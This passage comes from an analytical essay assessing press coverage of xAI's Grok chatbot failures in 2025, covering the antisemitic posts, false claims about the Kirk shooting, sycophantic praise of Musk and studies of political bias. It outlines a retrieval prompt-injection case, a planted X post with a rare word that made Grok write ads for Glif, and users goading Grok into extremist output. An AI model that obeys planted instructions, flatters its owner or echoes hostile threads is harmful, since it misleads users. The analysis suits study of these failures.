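In his Pentagon article, Tangermann treated the searches as evidence that Musk had pushed Grok to echo his beliefs. The Associated Press was more careful, writing in a story carried by the Arizona Daily Star that they appeared to be "a different problem" from the antisemitic posts. Tangermann could still be right about the training. xAI had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had rewarded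 Grok for agreeing with Musk. But the searches are poor evidence that it did, because they could easily have arisen without anyone at xAI wanting them.

### September 2025: the shooting of Charlie Kirk

At the end of his article on the livestream, Tangermann warned that Grok 4 "could still willfully make up facts and struggle to tell what year it is". He was right to expect ordinary errors as well as political ones, though "willfully" is the wrong word for a language model. On 10 September, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Grok told users that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and that the footage was a meme with edited effects. It later wrote that he was dead, but the next morning it wrote that he was alive. Futurism reported all this in an article that Tangermann may or may not have written. Grok had also repeated a false claim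 from an account posing as a local Fox station that the killer was a 77-year-old Canadian.

Nothing points to xAI's instructions as the cause of Grok's false claims about the Charlie Kirk shooting. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) records that Perplexity's chatbot and Google's AI also spread false information about the shooting, and those companies write their own prompts. A model's training text contains nothing about an event a few hours old, so its answers depend on search results, and in those hours a search of X returned jokes and fakes along with the news. Futurism did not blame Musk's politics either, and wrote that even the best chatbots struggle with conflicting claims about breaking news.

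### November 2025: Musk against everybody

In November, Grok began ranking Musk above nearly anyone users named. It said it would have picked him ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft, and it rated him a better film star than Tom Cruise. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that when users doubted his fitness, Grok listed his youthful training in judo, karate and "no-rules street fighting". Users then asked about cruder contests, and Grok said he would win those too. One of them appears in the headline of 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'*. Landymore covered the story for Futurism.

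On Thursday 20 November, Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting" into absurd praise of him, while Grok's more embarrassing posts were disappearing from X. Adversarial prompting is writing input designed to draw out answers the developer does not want. 404 Media suggested instead that somebody had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok to favour Musk.

Outsiders can manipulate Grok. In February 2025, Willison described how a user, Fabian Stelzer, had posted a made-up word on X with a disguised instruction. Grok searched X before replying, so anyone who used the word in a question got a haiku praising an AI product called Glif. The trick relied on a word so rare that the search was bound to find the planted post, whereas Musk's name appears in an enormous number of posts. Musk also gave no example of a prompt that had caused the failure.

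His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the order of events. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* reports that users began "pushing Grok with increasingly pointed matchups" once they had spotted the pattern, so the pattern came first. One question was simply whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. Grok hedged, then chose Musk for "holistic fitness", citing his working weeks of 80 to 100 hours. Goading may well explain the crudest answers, but not this one, which requires some existing lean towards Musk, whether from a line in the prompt, from training, or from a surviving form of the habit seen in July.

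### Which causes are documented

The February and May failures have a documented cause in Grok's prompt, although nobody outside xAI has seen the wording used in May. xAI also attributes the Nazi posts of July to the prompt. A prompt alone may not have been enough to produce those posts, but it is a much more plausible explanation for the February failure, since almost any model would follow an ordinary instruction to skip certain sources.

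Grok 4 searched for Musk's views and for its own surname because of how the model handled questions about itself, not because of its instructions. The death-penalty answers probably came from the model too, although xAI did not explain them in detail. The errors about Kirk were of a kind that chatbots commonly make during breaking news. The flattery of November 2025 remains unexplained. Musk's account does not fit the milder answers, and nobody had read an instruction that would confirm 404 Media's theory, as somebody had in the February case.

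## Did Musk's aims cause the failures?

Tangermann's articles imply a theory of what went wrong with Grok, though he never set it out in full. In spring 2025 he wrote that Musk's efforts had "done little" to pull Grok away from political reality. By mid-July he wrote that Musk had pushed Grok to echo his "right-wing extremist beliefs". An unsigned Futurism article from the same month more bluntly presented the Nazi posts as a sign of how hard xAI was finding it to align Grok with Musk's "twisted and often racist worldviews".

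This theory combines three claims that need separate evidence: that Musk's aims shaped the instructions xAI gave Grok, that those instructions produced the extremist posts, and that by "truth-seeking" Musk really meant agreeing with him.

### Musk's complaints and Grok's instructions

The best evidence that Musk's aims shaped the instructions came in September 2025, when the New York Times published "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image". Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API, which gives programmers direct access to the model. As The Decoder explains, they also supplied the system prompts xAI had used at various dates, in effect recreating older versions of the chatbot. The analysis covered thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral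 Political Answers* (2025). Unlike a collection of screenshots, this method can show what the instructions did, because the questions stayed the same while the instructions changed.

FlowingData (2025), a site about data and charts, quotes the main result: by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. So the updates clearly moved Grok to the right overall, but they worked worst on social issues, which are usually what people have in mind when they complain about "woke" AI.

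Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), a public radio interview with the Times reporter Kate Conger, gives the clearest case. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer to the same question then became "low fertility rates", a long-standing worry of his. Musk's June complaint about Grok's answer on political violence had no visible effect until the new public prompt appeared in early July.

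Tangermann was right that Musk's opinions were reaching Grok's instructions in July 2025. The evidence is weaker for the two earlier scandals, which xAI blamed on employees. Futurism pointed out that Musk shared a documentary promoting the "white genocide" theory while Grok was bringing up the subject in May. That doesn't show who edited the prompt, though it makes it plausible that somebody at xAI wanted to please him or that he asked for the change.

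### From the instructions to the Nazi posts

xAI itself blamed its instructions for the Nazi posts, so the open question is how far those instructions came from Musk's political aims. Only one of the three lines that Willison reproduced mentions political correctness, and xAI has not said how much each line contributed.

The Times analysis can't show whether Musk's aims caused the failures. Its reporters presumably relied on the published prompts, which did not include the revived lines. They also measured answers to survey questions, and a chatbot can move to the right on taxes without becoming more likely to praise Hitler.

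Musk offered a different explanation in July 2025, saying that prompt edits could not overcome the "garbage" in the underlying model. He had complained similarly about Grok's training text in 2023. The answers that moved left give him some support, because they suggest that a prompt only partly controls a model. But xAI chose the text and trained the model. Experts who spoke to CNN thought the likely cause was how xAI trained and rewarded the model, though none of them had direct knowledge of its methods. The "garbage" also does not explain the timing, since it was presumably in the model for months, whereas xAI said the faulty update ran for 16 hours.

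Patrick Hall's point that language models do not precisely understand their prompts is a better objection to Tangermann's theory. Suppose an engineer, thinking of rude jokes, writes in the prompt that Grok is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The model has learned from the internet how people who describe themselves that way tend to write, and some of them are antisemites. In a hostile thread, it may write as they would. Musk's aim would have helped to cause the posts, even though nobody at xAI wanted them. Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, also argues that Musk's modifications caused the antisemitic output, though he admits that he has no expertise in the technology.

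Antisemitic output is weak evidence about the politics of a chatbot's owner, because other chatbots have produced racist posts without an owner who wanted an "anti-woke" AI. *Incident 1146*, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Microsoft's Tay as a similar case. Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter in March 2016 after users goaded it. Tikvah (2025), a Jewish ideas publication, cites findings by Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt that language models outside Musk's control also produce such output.

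Users also goaded Grok in July 2025. Czopek reports that "Cindy Steinberg" was a troll account that had called the children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." The user was plainly trying to get an answer like that. But xAI could have learned from Tay, nine years earlier, what users of the same site could do to a bot that copied them, and it had revived instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it answered.

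Musk's aims may also have contributed by leading xAI to leave out controls. Tangermann reported that, according to The Information's source, the version of Grok on X seemed to lack basic controls, but he did not connect this to anything Musk had said about truth. Yet Fortune had reported in February 2025 that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, and that Musk presented this as making it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". xAI also offered an "Unhinged Mode", whose replies its help page described as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". If Musk saw weak controls as part of seeking the truth, his aim made the July posts more likely, regardless of what the 16-hour update did.

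This link is stronger than the one Tangermann drew, because it doesn't require Musk to have wanted a chatbot with extremist beliefs. The weakness may also have lasted. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) summarises a report in which the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, still found Grok poor at recognising and countering antisemitism six months after the scandal.

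### What "truth-seeking" meant

xAI's written instructions linked truth-seeking to being non-partisan, not to agreeing with Musk. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on how to audit language models for ideological bias, reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt. The prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and instead pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". It also told Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values".

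Musk's interventions, by contrast, replaced one debatable opinion with another that he held. No evidence can establish the single greatest threat to Western civilization, so a system that followed the evidence would have explained why the question has no factual answer, or set out several candidates. xAI still said it was "training only truth-seeking" in its statement about removing the Nazi posts, which The Intercept (2025) quotes.

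The obvious objection to blaming Musk's aims is that Grok kept contradicting him. Morris (2025) reported in *Is Elon Musk a good person?* that Grok answered no, for reasons ranging from spreading misinformation to labour practices at his companies. Gizmodo noted that Grok had fact-checked Musk's claims about "white genocide" a couple of months before Grok began raising the subject everywhere. On 9 November 2026, Landymore reported that Grok had rebuked Musk for being friendly with a Nazi on X. By then Musk had been promising to correct Grok's politics for almost three years.

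These cases show that xAI had not made Grok a reliable mouthpiece for Musk, but they are much weaker evidence of whether he wanted one. Some are also weak evidence of what Grok usually says. For *Elon Musk's Own AI Thinks He's "Dangerous"*, the advocacy group Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE) asked Grok 3 about Musk's "hateful online rhetoric" and his links to extremists. A chatbot that tends to accept the premise of a question was likely to give a critical answer.

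*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the positions that six language models took on 107 propositions from Swedish politics when given neutral requests. Grok's scores had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models, at 0.627, where 1 would be a perfect match. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored -0.459, which is mild opposition, while the others averaged +0.827. Grok was more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public (+1.364 against +0.537) and to life sentences for teenagers (+1.067 against +0.358).

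The other models leaned towards the last two measures as well. They also supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the country's Gender Recognition Act, which is an odd combination, so part of every score may reflect a tendency to write in favour of whatever a user proposes. The gap between Grok and the other models is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Grok was to the right of its rivals on migration, crime and gender, although it ranked the propositions in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.627).

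Two other studies examined Grokipedia, the Grok-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four language models, including Grok, to judge the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grokipedia's articles were favorable to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less favorable to those with socially liberal views. The researchers did not treat their measure of bias as absolute.

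Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared both encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference, because Grokipedia moved the most conservative figures further right and the most liberal ones further left. Making a liberal look more radical can be a form of hostility, so this pattern does not prove that Grokipedia is fair. But Koch and Posztos found no extra bias in the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political spending group, America PAC, had spent money. One might have expected some if xAI had built Grokipedia to serve Musk's political interests.

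None of these studies can establish why Grok leans right, though it is natural to suspect xAI's own choices, because rivals trained on much the same internet data lean less. The lean could also reinforce itself, since Tech Policy Press describes Grokipedia as a source of training data for Grok. In these studies, Grok is to the right of its competitors but does not simply repeat Musk's views. This makes Tangermann's two pictures of Grok easier to reconcile, because a model can correct Trump on the price of petrol, lean right on migration, and still have too few safeguards to keep it from going along with a thread full of antisemites.

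### Musk's case against other chatbots

Musk's complaint about rival products has some basis. Early in 2024, Google had to pause its Gemini chatbot's image feature because it was adding racial diversity to historical scenes where it made no sense. The researcher Renée DiResta explains that Google had apparently been trying to avoid the opposite fault, such as showing only men when users asked for pictures of lawyers. Musk wrote that the episode had exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Google had clearly let a social aim override accuracy, but Musk's description is wildly exaggerated. Google apologised for the overcorrection and set about fixing it.

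The Swedish results also support Musk, since the five other models favoured a third legal gender on average. An NDTV opinion column replies to complaints about Grok that the truth, not the chatbot, has a "woke" bias. This argument works for the column's example, the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and the election result behind it, but not for questions of value such as legal gender, or for Grok's earlier choice of Harris over Trump. Musk had identified a real problem, but judging by the fertility answer, his remedy was to substitute his own leaning.

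### What a short news item can show

The public posts that Tangermann relied on are poor evidence of why Grok wrote something. For example, in an exchange that the blogger thezvi collected, one user on X wrote that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know", and another asked Grok what there was to know. Grok replied with a list that included "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". New instructions could have caused this, or Grok could have filled in what the first post hinted at. Thezvi thought that both explanations were still possible, at least "if you are willing to stretch".

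To tell them apart, a reporter would have to ask the same question many times under the old and the new prompt, roughly as the Times later did. Asking Grok is no substitute, although Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* bases its headline on Grok's own account of its behaviour. Tangermann could not have run the Times's experiment overnight, but he could have written only that Musk's views were a likely influence on Grok, which was a fair inference in July.

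Tangermann was not alone in going further. According to a Variety excerpt in the AI Incident Database, Musk said that making Grok less politically correct had left it "too eager to please". Other outlets' quotations from him don't include that admission. The database gathers 34 press reports on the July posts, none of them from Futurism. Nobody appears to have published a criticism or correction of Tangermann's Grok coverage, but that may only mean that few people outside Futurism's readership examined it closely.
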